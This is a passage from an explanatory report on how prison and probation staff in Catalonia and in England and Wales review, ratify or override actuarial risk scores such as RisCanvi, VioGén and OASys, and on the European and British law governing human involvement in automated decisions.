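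An experiment could test whether officers notice things the tool misses. Officers would record their own rating before seeing the score, then say whether they wanted to change the tool's level and why. A random draw would decide whether each change took effect. The refused requests would be the most useful cases, because those people would get the same supervision as others at the tool's level. If 30% of those whom officers had wanted to move from medium to high reoffended, compared with 20% of the rest of the medium group, the officers had noticed something the tool missed.

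The experiment would need a large service. With 100 refused requests and a true reoffending rate of 30%, chance alone could put the observed rate between about 21% and 39%. With 400, the range narrows to between about 25% and 35%. If officers asked to raise someone from medium to high in 2% of assessments and the service refused half of these requests at random, it would need 40,000 assessments to reach 400 refusals. The service would also have to exempt emergencies, such as a credible threat to kill a former partner, and an officer's objection is most likely to be right in those cases.

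## The case that staff review protects little

Defenders and critics of overrides both assume that staff form their own view of a score. Some legal scholars and civil society groups doubt this. They think staff have the formal power to decide but in practice approve the risk level the computer assigns, so a prisoner gains little from having a person in the process. Whether they are right also matters legally, because European and British rules treat a decision differently when a person has really taken part in it.

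### Why staff might simply sign

*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) makes this case about two Spanish systems, RisCanvi and VioGén. Police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The article appeared in July 2026 in the Oñati Socio-Legal Series, a journal of law and sociology.

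Part of the argument concerns automation bias. Officials with many files and tight deadlines use the score as a shortcut, and a number from a statistical model looks objective. The other part is that officials who contradict the system risk more blame. They have to justify the decision in writing, and they answer for it alone if the prisoner commits a crime on leave. If the system had assigned the same level and the official had accepted it, people would blame the protocol. Judges who decide on leave and parole face similar pressure when a prisoner's file lists a high risk level.

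These two explanations call for different remedies. Training might help an official who trusts the score too much, but it would do little for one who already thinks the score is wrong and signs out of fear. Martínez Cristóbal therefore asks for training, enough time to study each case, and protection for staff who give reasons for disagreeing.

The article is based on legislation, academic literature, institutional documents and technical evaluations, mainly the Dribia audit of RisCanvi and a 2022 report on VioGén by Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. It contains no case files showing how an official went from the score to the decision. A tool's error rates cannot replace such files, because they do not show what staff did when the tool was wrong.

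Martínez Cristóbal cites the Eticas report's figure that police changed about 5% of VioGén's risk levels. But officers could only raise levels, so the figure leaves out cases where they thought a level was too high. The article gives no equivalent figure for RisCanvi. A broader claim, that workers accept an algorithm's recommendation 70% to 90% of the time, comes from a company's blog post on complying with EU law. Even if the claim is correct, it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the recommendations were right.

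The abstract states that human oversight "proves ineffective in practice", but the conclusion says only that it risks being ineffective. The documents support the weaker statement, because they give good reasons to expect staff to ratify the scores but do not measure whether they do.

### The Eticas audit

Eticas later audited RisCanvi with Irídia, a human rights organisation in Barcelona. The audit was adversarial, meaning that Eticas tried to reconstruct from the outside how the system works. Eticas writes in *Automating (In)Justice* that it analysed public data and interviewed prisoners as well as staff inside and outside the justice system. Desmarais reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* that the data covered 3,600 people released in 2015.

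Eticas concludes that RisCanvi runs with "minimal human intervention" and that staff change its results in fewer than 5% of cases. It also found that professionals who use the tool often do not fully understand it and have limited influence over its results. The second finding bears more directly on the quality of review. Suppose a psychologist sees a high risk level for a prisoner who has behaved well for years, and suspects that an old escape attempt explains it. Unless she knows how much weight the tool gives that item, she cannot tell whether it produced the high level or a colleague made a data entry error.

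The 5% figure is harder to use, because Eticas gives no source for it in its summary. Its chief executive, Gemma Galdon Clavell, told Euronews that "there's no measurement and no inside data" on how people handle the algorithm's suggestions. Interviews could give a rough estimate of how often staff change risk levels, but Eticas would not know which cases they changed or how closely they had reviewed the others.

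Desmarais also quotes the audit as finding that many people who work with RisCanvi do not trust it, which fits poorly with automation bias. Staff who distrust a score but leave it unchanged may fear blame, lack time, or believe that a change would make no difference. Eticas also complained that RisCanvi fails to standardise outcomes and reduce discretion, which is surprising in a system where people supposedly do very little. Both findings can be true if staff use their discretion when they answer the questions, before there is a risk level to review.

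The criminologist Daniel Varona (2024) writes in *Algoritmos e inteligencia artificial en el sistema de justicia penal* that when Catalonia introduced RisCanvi, nobody gave judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers detailed information about it. A medium or high risk level was normally enough for the prosecutor to contest any leave the prisoner had been granted. Varona warns that people who do not know a tool's limitations will shift responsibility onto it, assuming that the machine must have some reason for a high rating.

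Varona's account also contains evidence that prison boards do not always follow the risk level. A prosecutor can contest leave only after someone has granted it, so some boards must have granted leave to prisoners with a medium or high risk level. Varona does not say how many.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or legislation authorises them with suitable safeguards. Under a literal reading of "solely", an organisation could avoid these limits simply by having an employee sign each result.

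The EU Court of Justice made a related argument harder to use in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. When a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her little about how it had calculated her score, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

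The Court held that SCHUFA still fell under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and the calculation was plainly automated. On the score's effect, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, companies could get round Article 22 by having one body calculate and another decide. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relies on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

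If the same reasoning applied to prisons, it would be important to know how judges and boards respond to a high level. Imagine that 100 prisoners apply for parole, 10 of them rated high. The judges refuse all 10, and for other reasons they also refuse 40 of the remaining 90. If a high level counts as advice to refuse and any other level as advice to release, the decisions match the advice in only 60 cases, so the judges look independent even though they released nobody rated high. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, those 10 refusals would matter most, though a court would also have to ask whether the judges would have refused the same people without seeing the level.

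The SCHUFA judgment does not settle the matter for prisons. SCHUFA is a private company, and a separate EU directive, 2016/680, covers most data that authorities process to carry out criminal penalties. Article 11 of that directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a court could apply the judgment's reasoning to prisons. Catalonia also has validators between the program and the judges. The risk level is not solely automated if they really examine the case, but if they sign everything, the prison is in much the same position as SCHUFA.

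### The British test of meaningful involvement

British law now addresses decisions that an employee merely signs. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions, and the new provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The rules for authorities that carry out criminal penalties are in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

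The 2025 Act does not define "meaningful", but it uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who clicks "confirm" on every file without reading it has had that opportunity. Parliament chose different words for prisons and police, so it presumably expected their staff to do more than have a chance to object. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public sector innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, likewise says that review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and not just a token gesture.

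The definition became stricter, but failing to meet it now has milder consequences. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes how the general data protection rules moved from prohibiting automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it or obtain human intervention. The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* objected that this would remove the right to meaningful human involvement for every decision that does not use specially protected data. Under the law enforcement rules, a significant decision that uses sensitive data still needs explicit consent or legal authority if no human is meaningfully involved.

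Those rules also let an authority omit the safeguards where necessary to avoid prejudicing the execution of criminal penalties. The authority must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A score could therefore take effect before its human review, which makes the quality of that review more important.

Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, and the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. Human involvement is easy to show on paper in England and Wales, where staff choose the risk of serious harm rating themselves. But because the law refers to profiling, an assessor may still have to show that the rating does more than repeat the score.

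### Article 14 and the postponed AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies and authorities that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its outputs and to remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the article. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

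A warning on the screen and a button for changing the risk level might largely satisfy the design duty, but they would not give an officer more time or a manager who defends reasoned disagreement. The duty to support overseers comes closer to addressing Martínez Cristóbal's complaint, but to check compliance, an inspector would have to examine how the prison works as well as its software.

Under the Act, tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending are high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not change this classification, but it is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet.

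None of these duties applies to RisCanvi yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. RisCanvi's deadline would be August 2030 unless Catalonia significantly redesigns it. The delay weakens the claim that the Act's oversight mandate has failed in practice, because prisons have not yet had to follow it.

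### Is RisCanvi an AI system?

If RisCanvi is not AI as the Act defines it, Article 14 will never apply to the present version. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an assessment by a team of mainly legal scholars and statisticians, takes the view that it is not. The team reads the definition as requiring some capacity to adapt or learn after deployment, which RisCanvi lacks. Varona agrees, for the same reason, that RisCanvi is not strictly AI, and AlgorithmWatch describes it as a deterministic statistical model.

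Eticas and Martínez Cristóbal both judge RisCanvi by the Act's requirements, and the Act's wording gives some support for doing so. Under Article 3, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and "may" suggests that a system with fixed weights can still qualify. The definition also requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

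On that reading, some parts of RisCanvi could count as AI and others not. The scale for violence in prison looks like a set of human rules, because experts chose its weights. The general reoffending scale is more plausibly AI, because its weights come from past cases. The case for calling it AI is still modest, since the program now only multiplies and adds.

The dispute may not last. Desmarais reports that Dribia recommended replacing RisCanvi with a system based on modern AI. Such a system would be easier to classify as AI, and if Catalonia adopted it after December 2027, the duties would apply at once, without the grace period until 2030.

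### The reply from Catalonia

The Catalan administration answers that RisCanvi informs decisions but trained professionals make them. Jordi Camps, an official in the administration, told AlgorithmWatch that 750 people work with the tool daily, including psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators. About 100 of them are validators. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the tool's development at the University of Barcelona, told Euronews that it reduces errors when prisoners are released and helps professionals across the justice system work together. He also said the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015, the year Eticas's data comes from.

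The reply is partly persuasive. Staff interview prisoners every six months and must judge many things that can change, so they put considerable thought into a risk level before a validator sees it. The number of files alone also doesn't make careful validation impossible. According to Eticas, RisCanvi affected the cases of about 7,700 people in 2022. If each person were assessed twice a year, 100 validators would each have about 154 files a year, or about three a week. That is far fewer than hundreds a day, although validators may have other duties and some prisoners need more frequent assessments.

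Answering the questions carefully does not replace reviewing the result. If RisCanvi's weights suit a particular prisoner badly, the risk level can be wrong even when every answer is right, and only someone who questions the level will notice. Camps's 95% agreement figure does not show whether validators question it. He also describes the teams as trained, but Eticas found in interviews that staff had no training in how the tool works or in its weights.

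### Telling ratification from review

A prison service could test whether staff catch errors by putting some into practice files. Suppose 20 files in 1,000 contain another man's convictions. A team that approves every score agrees with the tool 100% of the time, while a careful team that catches 18 of the errors and changes those scores agrees 98.2% of the time. The number of errors caught therefore distinguishes the two teams much better than the agreement rate does.

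Some of the files should have correct answers and a decisive fact that no item covers, such as a recent stroke. Otherwise the test would only measure whether staff notice wrong answers. The practice files should also be mixed in with ordinary work, because staff who know they are being tested will read more carefully. Experiments elsewhere have used wrong advice in a similar way to study automation bias, but Catalan validators work under different rules and pressures.

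Researchers could also use existing records to test whether boards and judges, as well as validators, rely on the risk label. Prisoners who score just below and just above a cut-off are almost equally risky, but one group is labelled medium and the other high. Boards that examined each case for themselves should treat the two groups nearly alike. If boards granted leave to 55% of 400 prisoners just below the cut-off and 30% of 400 just above it, most of the 25-point gap would come from the label, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points.

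The researchers would need the risk level the program first calculated, since validators may have changed it for prisoners they had doubts about. They would also need to check for item-level adjustment. If it has kept certain prisoners out of the high group, an unusually large number of scores will fall just below the cutoff, and the prisoners on either side will no longer be comparable.

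## How staff risk ratings relate to scores in England and Wales

Staff in England and Wales set the risk of serious harm rating themselves, so the evidence there covers how closely their ratings match the scores and which of the two better predicts serious offences.

### Four steps from score to rating

An assessor first screens the case for signs that the person could cause serious harm, which OASys defines as a life-threatening or traumatic event from which recovery would be difficult or impossible. The assessor then follows the four-step process in HMPPS guidance.

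Assessors first look up the actuarial scores. The most important is the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP), which estimates the likelihood of serious reoffending within two years. A separate Violent Reoffending Predictor is mainly useful for less serious violence, and men with sexual convictions also have scores for sexual reoffending. The violent part of the CSRP falls with each month, up to 36, that someone spends in the community without a new conviction or a return to custody. Assessors therefore recalculate it at key points during supervision.

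In step two the assessor considers what makes this person more or less likely to cause serious harm. A protective factor has to be active in the person's life, so the absence of a drug problem does not count. Many of the risk factors, such as alcohol misuse, are already in the CSRP. HMPPS asks assessors to identify circumstances that the score leaves out, but does not expect them to understand its mathematics. This makes double counting hard to avoid, because an assessor who does not know how much weight drinking has in the score cannot tell whether to add more.

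In step three, the assessor considers immediacy by asking how soon harm might occur, whether the person can reach likely victims, and whether the circumstances of earlier offences are recurring. Under HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Dynamic inspection of public protection. Case assessment rules and guidance (CARaG)* (2026), being unable to reach victims because of imprisonment is not in itself a reason for a lower rating.

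In step four the assessor chooses one of four risk levels. Low means that current evidence does not indicate a likelihood of serious harm. Medium means that the person could cause serious harm but is unlikely to do so unless circumstances change. High means that the person could cause serious harm at any time, and very high means that they are more likely than not to do so imminently.

Staff ratings and score bands use the same labels but define them differently. A CSRP score is very high from 6.9% over two years, whereas a very high staff rating implies a chance above 50% in the near future. An assessor who thinks a man's score of 8% is exactly right could therefore reasonably rate him high, or even medium.

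### What staff can change

Once staff have answered the OASys questions, they cannot replace the calculated percentage with one of their own, but they have discretion over the risk level. HMPPS's *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending* likewise states that the sexual reoffending score does not automatically determine the level at which staff manage someone.

Assessors need a "clear rationale" for departing from the scores. For a low rating, the scores should be low, unless there is reason to think they overestimate the risk. For a medium rating, they should be medium, unless there is reason to think they are too high or too low. For a high or very high rating, they should be high or above, unless the assessor can explain why they underestimate the risk. An assessor can therefore give a high rating to someone with a very high score without explaining the difference.

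The assessor records the reasons in OASys and has to explain why the opposing evidence carries less weight. Nobody may set or change a risk level without completing a formal assessment. HMPPS recommends discussing the choice between medium and high with colleagues or a line manager, because it is one of the hardest and greatly affects supervision. Managers countersign some OASys assessments, but the guidance does not require a manager's approval to depart from the score.

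HMPPS illustrates the process with three sample rationales. In one, the assessor rates a man above his medium CSRP score because of fights and a makeshift weapon in prison. None of the three is for a rating below the score, although the rules allow it. In January 2026 HMPPS removed an instruction to staff not to inflate risk because of anxiety or access to resources, without giving a reason in its list of changes.

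### A medium score and a high rating

Suppose Martin, who is 46, is serving a community order for a common assault on his former partner. At the start of the order his CSRP score was 0.8%, which is low. Since then he has lost his job, started drinking again and moved in with a friend who lives two streets from his former partner. Police have been called to her home six times in the past, but none of these incidents led to a conviction.

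His officer updates the answers about work and alcohol, and the score rises to 1.2%, which is medium. The officer notes that the score leaves out the six call-outs and the new address. In his favour, Martin has kept every appointment and has never seriously injured anyone. The officer concludes that he could seriously assault his former partner at any time, but does not think an attack is more likely than not soon, and so rates him as high.

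Martin has moved from low to high in two stages, first through the score and then through the officer's judgement. His file contains a score of 1.2%, a rating of high and a written explanation, but no entry marked as an override. The officer might think Martin's chance of committing a serious offence is well above 1.2%, or might accept that figure and worry mainly about how little would have to change before he committed one.

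HMPPS tells staff that overriding scores in domestic abuse cases usually makes predictions less accurate, because practitioners weigh the extra information differently. It also reports that the scores predict proven reoffending as accurately for people with domestic abuse concerns as for others. But both findings concern reoffending, and the accuracy test counts only offences that led to a sanction. If Martin's former partner never reports the next assault, or withdraws her statement, the test will count him as not having reoffended. HMPPS accepts that much domestic abuse never comes to light, and that it lacks the data to establish how well the CSRP predicts newer offences such as non-fatal strangulation.

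### How staff rated people between 2005 and 2008

The main published evidence on these ratings is old. In *A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)*, Moore (2015) and two other government researchers, Philip Howard and Wendy Smith-Yau, analysed 516,461 probation assessments from 2005 to 2008. Staff rated 43% of people low risk, 48% medium, 8.3% high and 0.3% very high.

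The share of people rated high or very high risk rose from 5.8% in early 2005 to 9.9% in late 2008, which the researchers found broadly justified by changes in the people assessed. The larger shift was from low to medium. Low ratings fell from 62% to 36%, partly because staff were told from about 2006 not to assess most people in the lowest supervision tier, all of whom had to be low risk.

Staff ratings of individuals were largely predictable. The researchers used a checklist of ten questions, covering matters such as serious violent convictions and the use of weapons, to predict which people staff would rate high or very high. Staff gave one of these ratings to 0.3% of people with none of the checklist items and to 70% of those with six or more. The checklist predicted the staff rating with an AUC of 0.87, higher than the same research team achieved when it used OASys data to predict reoffending.

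Even so, the rating depended partly on where a person lived. In the second half of 2008, Lincolnshire's staff rated 54 people in every 1,000 as high or very high, while a model based on the checklist, age and gender predicted 98. Merseyside's staff gave these ratings to 125 in 1,000, against a prediction of 82. Of the 42 probation areas, 26 had significantly fewer people in the top two levels than predicted and 10 had significantly more, among them London and Greater Manchester. Areas with more serious violence and weapon use tended to exceed their predictions. Staff there may have been more willing to give high ratings, or the offences may have been worse than a yes-or-no checklist could show.

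Moore cites a 2009 study by Morton that tested consistency directly by having 178 assessors each rate one of three case studies. In two of the three, assessors agreed poorly on the person's highest level of risk and on whether the case needed a full risk analysis.

OASys recorded what it called an override only in the decision about whether to do a full analysis. After the screening questions, staff could ask for a full analysis that the answers did not require, or skip one that they did. Skipping it required clear evidence and a senior practitioner's countersignature, yet the share of cases in which staff did so ranged from 2% in Hampshire to 26% in Humberside. Use of the other override, which asked for an analysis, ranged from 16% to 56%. This second override made little practical difference, because it was the sole reason for the analysis in only 2% of cases. In the rest, another answer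 had already triggered one.

These percentages measure how often staff changed the amount of work done on a case, not how often they rejected a risk score. An officer could request the full analysis and then still rate the person as low risk. There was no clear link between an area's use of these overrides and how far its ratings were above or below the prediction.

### Which predicted serious offences better

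The same researchers followed 205,448 assessed people for two years to see who committed a "grave" offence, meaning homicide, attempted murder, wounding, rape, arson, robbery or aggravated burglary. They compared the staff ratings with an actuarial score for violent reoffending, the first version of the OASys Violence Predictor. To make the comparison fair, they divided the scores into four groups the same sizes as the four rating levels. A total of 5,713 people (2.8%) had a proven grave reoffence.

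| Level (number of people) | Grave reoffending when grouped by staff rating | Grave reoffending when grouped by score |
|---|---|---|
| Low (96,271) | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Medium (95,412) | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| High (13,341) | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Very high (424) | 5.4% | 21.0% |

The AUC was 0.60 for the staff ratings and 0.70 for the score. The top two groups contained about 7% of the people. These groups included 24% of those who went on to commit a grave offence when people were grouped by score, and 12% when they were grouped by staff rating. Staff had rated 30% of these offenders low, while 14% were in the lowest score group.

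Staff hardly distinguished between high and very high risk. By definition, a very high rating meant that serious harm was more likely than not to happen imminently, but only about 1 in 20 people with that rating had a proven grave reoffence within two years. Some of the rest may have caused harm that never reached a court, and the close supervision that comes with a very high rating may have stopped others from causing harm.

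To test whether supervision explained why the ratings did worse than the score, the researchers repeated the comparison with 42,631 people whose community sentences involved no supervision or treatment, such as those who only had to do unpaid work. Neither AUC changed by more than 0.002, so effective supervision does not seem to account for the gap. However, staff had rated only 560 of these people high or very high.

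The choice of offences matters more. Robbery and arson count as grave, but many robberies do not cause the lasting harm that staff are asked to rate. When the researchers counted only homicide, wounding and contact sexual offences, the gap narrowed, with an AUC of 0.61 for the ratings and 0.67 for the score. They also left out anyone recalled to prison before committing a grave offence. Staff may have rightly judged some of those people dangerous, so leaving them out could make the ratings look less accurate than they were.

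The study shows that the ratings were a poor substitute for a score. It does not show that staff made matters worse by departing from the score. Staff had never seen the violence predictor, which came into use in August 2009, after the last of these assessments. Like older studies, this one compares clinical judgement with a formula, and it does not test whether a rating adds anything for someone who already knows the score. The researchers concluded that giving scores more influence over the ratings would probably improve public protection. Their work led to a new predictor of serious reoffending, which the CSRP replaced in February 2026.

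### Inspectors and the quality of ratings

More recent information comes mainly from inspectors. They record the practitioner's rating in every case they examine and decide whether it was reasonable on the information available at the time. They accept that either rating could be reasonable when a case is near the boundary between two levels. HM Inspectorate of Probation judges assessments against its own questions rather than HMPPS policy, so an inspector could accept a rating that differs from the score or reject one that matches it.

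The best-known inspection figures measure something broader than how staff risk ratings relate to scores. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) found that two-thirds of cases fell short of the standards for public protection. *NAO flags concerns over Probation Service reform programme* (Dunton, 2025) reports a similar finding from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that practitioners adequately assessed the risk of harm in 28% of cases in 2024, down from 60% in 2018–19.

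An officer who forgets to ask the police about domestic abuse has done an inadequate assessment but may still have chosen the right risk level, so the 72% figure does not measure how many ratings were wrong. A thorough, carefully reasoned assessment can also misjudge the person. The figures do weaken one argument for discretion, that staff know things the score leaves out, because an officer who has not obtained records of police call-outs cannot correct a score that omits them. When the Inspectorate examined public protection in six regions up to March 2026, it found that staff often made poor use of the information available and showed too little professional curiosity. It linked this to vacancies, inexperience, heavy workloads and poor information sharing between agencies.

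High and very high ratings are now much more common in at least one region. HM Inspectorate of Probation reports that 36% of cases in the North West have these ratings. In late 2008, the four former probation areas that the region now covers (Cheshire, Cumbria, Lancashire and Merseyside) gave them in about 10% of assessments. But the new figure covers the whole caseload, about 30% of which is in prison, while the old one covers only assessments by the probation service. The comparison cannot show how much of the rise comes from stricter ratings and how much from a more serious caseload.

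### What a newer model found about prison violence

The government study *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to staff who raise a rating because of behaviour in prison. It tested ways to predict homicide and other serious non-sexual violence, using data on 274,811 people with convictions. Over the nine years from January 2015, 4.2% of them committed such an offence.

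Recorded violence in custody, especially against staff, was by far the most precise indicator of later serious violence among men. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the cohort average to commit serious violence, which implies a rate of about 17%. Part of that difference must come from their age, since young men have higher rates of serious violence anyway. The score then used to predict serious violence left out prison behaviour, although OASys included questions about it to inform staff's judgement.

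In HMPPS's example of the man with the makeshift weapon, the prison dealt with the matter internally, so his CSRP score does not reflect it. His officer has good reason to think the score is too low, but no guide to how much too low. Across all men, prison data improved the predictions modestly. Setchi and colleagues' model scored 0.139 with the prison data and 0.133 without it on a measure of how well it picked out the rare serious cases. Guessing would score about 0.045.

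Information can also be missing from a score because it is too recent. Staff usually reassess someone after a significant event, such as a new court appearance, so answers about drinking or relationships may be months old. The researchers thought this might explain why these factors predicted serious violence less well than they expected. An officer who saw the person last week may have newer information, but it would be best to update the answers and recalculate the score before considering a different rating.

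Twelve senior probation officers volunteered for one-to-one interviews for the study, but the report includes only their views on police data. It does not cover how they use scores or what makes them disagree with one. Many said that prompt news of arrests, domestic call-outs and weapon incidents would help them plan and manage cases more than it would help predict offences.

### Why there is no override rate

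No one appears to have published a national override rate for OASys. A researcher with access to every file would still have to make several debatable choices to calculate one. The table below shows 100 hypothetical people by CSRP band and staff rating.

| CSRP band | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high | Rated very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 6 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
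| High | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Very high | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The staff rating matches the score's label in 63 of the 100 cases, so on the simplest definition staff departed from the score in 37%. In three of those departures, one label was high and the other very high, a difference HMPPS does not ask staff to explain. Not counting these as departures lowers the figure to 34%. The line between medium and high has the greatest effect on supervision, and staff moved people across it in 16% of cases.

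Using another score would change all three figures, and the CSRP is the wrong starting point for some people because it does not predict child neglect or extremist offences. In the OASys data from 2005 to 2008, staff could give one person up to nine ratings, covering the risk to children, known adults, the public and staff, both in custody and in the community, and the risk to other prisoners. Researchers usually used the highest community rating, although a man might be high risk to one former partner and low risk to everyone else.

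None of these figures would show which mismatches were real disagreements with the score, or which matches came from item-level adjustment. The written rationales could help with the mismatches, since assessors are supposed to explain why a score is too high or too low, but someone would have to read a large sample or use software to sort them. The 2015 compendium did this for the screening overrides, but its categories, such as "offence", "violence" and "family", were too broad to show whether staff had found a new fact or counted an old one twice.

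A new system could collect better data from the start. *UK*, a 2025 article on OASys by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that HMPPS is developing a replacement called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths. A pilot began in December 2024, and a national launch is planned for 2026. The Ministry of Justice's description to Statewatch does not make clear whether the new tool will record departures from a score.

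One extra question would be enough to start with. Assessors could be asked whether they think the score is too high, too low or about right for the person, and why. Their answers would separate doubts about the probability from concerns about timing or a particular victim. Staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week of January 2025. At that rate, they would give 40,000 answers in just over four weeks.

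## How often RisCanvi levels are changed in Catalonia

RisCanvi produces a risk level that stands unless staff change it, so a change rate is easier to define in Catalonia than in England and Wales. However, the main published figure is an official's estimate. The fullest account of who changes levels and why comes from 20 interviews that Alemán Aróstegui held between June and October 2022.

### From the first interview to the judge

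A jurist, a psychologist, an educator and a social worker gather the information for an assessment. They answer yes or no to the ten items on the screening version, and a high risk level for any outcome leads to the full version. People convicted of violent offences go straight to the full version because, as a prison department psychologist told AlgorithmWatch, their screening always led to it anyway.

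In the full version, the psychologist is responsible for 14 of the 43 items, the jurist for 13, and the educator and social worker for 8 each. They write a short factual note on each item. The team should then meet under the direction of a validator, go through the notes and mark each risk factor as present, possibly present or absent. From these answers the program calculates risk levels for self-harm, violence in prison, breach of sentence, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The team can correct a level it disagrees with before the validator closes the assessment. The result is valid for six months, although Singh and Castillo found longer gaps between assessments in most prisoners' records.

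The prison's treatment board needs a current RisCanvi assessment before it can consider a prisoner's first classification, a move to a stricter or more open regime, leave or parole. The Catalan administration's Classification Service rules on leave of less than 48 hours. A prison supervision judge, who also hears from the prosecutor, rules on longer leave and parole, and a provincial court handles appeals.

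Staff told Alemán Aróstegui that they often skip parts of this procedure. Several said they always interview a prisoner for the first RisCanvi but not always for later ones. All but one of the team members said the validator rates the risk factors alone. One validator admitted this was the wrong way to do it, but said she had no time to meet the team. Validators rarely have direct contact with the prisoners, and the two Alemán Aróstegui interviewed had both started the work before being trained.

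### What the 95% figure covers

Jordi Camps, a Catalan official, put agreement at 95% or more in about 2021. The date is inferred from the AlgorithmWatch article, which mentions the EU's draft AI law and says that RisCanvi was introduced eleven years earlier. The article gives no period or number of assessments for the figure, and does not say how many changes raised a level. Eticas later put changes at under 5% without citing a source, so its figure may be the same estimate.

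Camps's remark leaves open what counts as a case. Suppose staff complete 100 full assessments, each containing five levels, and change 5% of the 500 levels. Those 25 changes could affect as many as 25 assessments, if each is in a different one, or as few as five, if staff change all five levels each time.

The rate of changes also depends on how many of the assessments are screenings. Dribia Data Research counted 70,270 screenings and 104,604 full assessments between 2010 and 2021. Most screenings give a low risk level, which staff may have little reason to change. If staff changed 5% of all these assessments but no screenings, they changed about 8% of the full assessments.

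High agreement is also less surprising when validators rate the 43 risk factors alone, because the program calculates its level from their answers. A validator who thinks a man is dangerous has probably marked him as hostile, impulsive and irresponsible, and those answers will probably raise the level the program gives him. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an independent reader of the file would reach the same level.

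The administration could count the changes instead of relying on the estimate, because its computer system shows officials whether someone has changed a level. If staff changed the level in 5% of the full assessments in Dribia's data, researchers would have about 5,200 changed assessments to study. They could see which levels staff raised or lowered, in which prisons and for which offences.

Dribia's auditors rebuilt RisCanvi's formulas from documents and counted how often their version gave a different level from the one on record. The audit's table shows discrepancies of 0.3% to 8%. The auditors treated the recorded level as the program's own output, so these figures measure how accurately they copied the formulas, not how often staff changed the level.

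### Two validators with different habits

RisCanvi's 2019 manual lets teams correct a level, but it does not list valid reasons or set out a procedure. Officials in the rehabilitation service told Alemán Aróstegui that professional judgement always ranks above RisCanvi. In their view, a team that disagrees with a level should leave the answers unchanged and change the level itself, by consensus and with reasons. An official in the Classification Service agreed and thought teams did this less often than they should.

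Alemán Aróstegui interviewed one validator from each of the two prisons in the study, Mas d'Enric in Tarragona and Ponent in Lleida. One of them said she changed levels regularly, and more and more often, because the levels now carried more weight in every decision. She raised levels for people convicted of sexual offences, who tend to be rated low, so that she could put intensive programmes in their treatment plans. When she lowered a level, it was usually because she thought it relied too heavily on facts that the prisoner could no longer change.

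The other validator usually agreed with the program and had changed very few levels, only ever raising them. When the program showed a high risk of self-harm that the team did not believe, she left it high. If the first validator changed 15% of her assessments and the second 1%, a service made up equally of people like them would change 8% overall, which would not reflect either validator's practice.

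When the first validator raises a level in a sexual offence case, she does so mainly to make intensive treatment available, not to improve the prediction. The rehabilitation service does not recommend that treatment for someone whose levels are all low. If the treatment works and the man does not reoffend, a study of accuracy would count her change as a mistake. Her reason for lowering levels is closer to a claim about risk, since she thinks the formula gives old facts too much weight.

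Some changes are not recorded as changes because staff influence the level through the notes and ratings instead. One of the validators said that when she disagrees with a level, she first checks whether altering the notes and ratings would produce a different result. She changes the level directly only if that fails. Checking the answers for mistakes is sensible, but because she does it when she dislikes the result, she is more likely to find mistakes that point in the direction she prefers. Two other members of staff said that people sometimes word their notes to make a lower rating more likely, and one of them mentioned notes on drug use and past misconduct in prison.

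Staff complained that many RisCanvi items are ambiguous, and the validators had trouble separating childhood maladjustment from a problematic upbringing in the family. A jurist said it was sometimes unclear which of a prisoner's offences was the main one, and this choice can alter several other answers. When a prisoner moves to a new team, its members sometimes interpret an item differently and rewrite notes that are still up to date. The risk level can then change even though nobody has overridden it and the prisoner has not changed.

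### Why teams leave levels they disagree with

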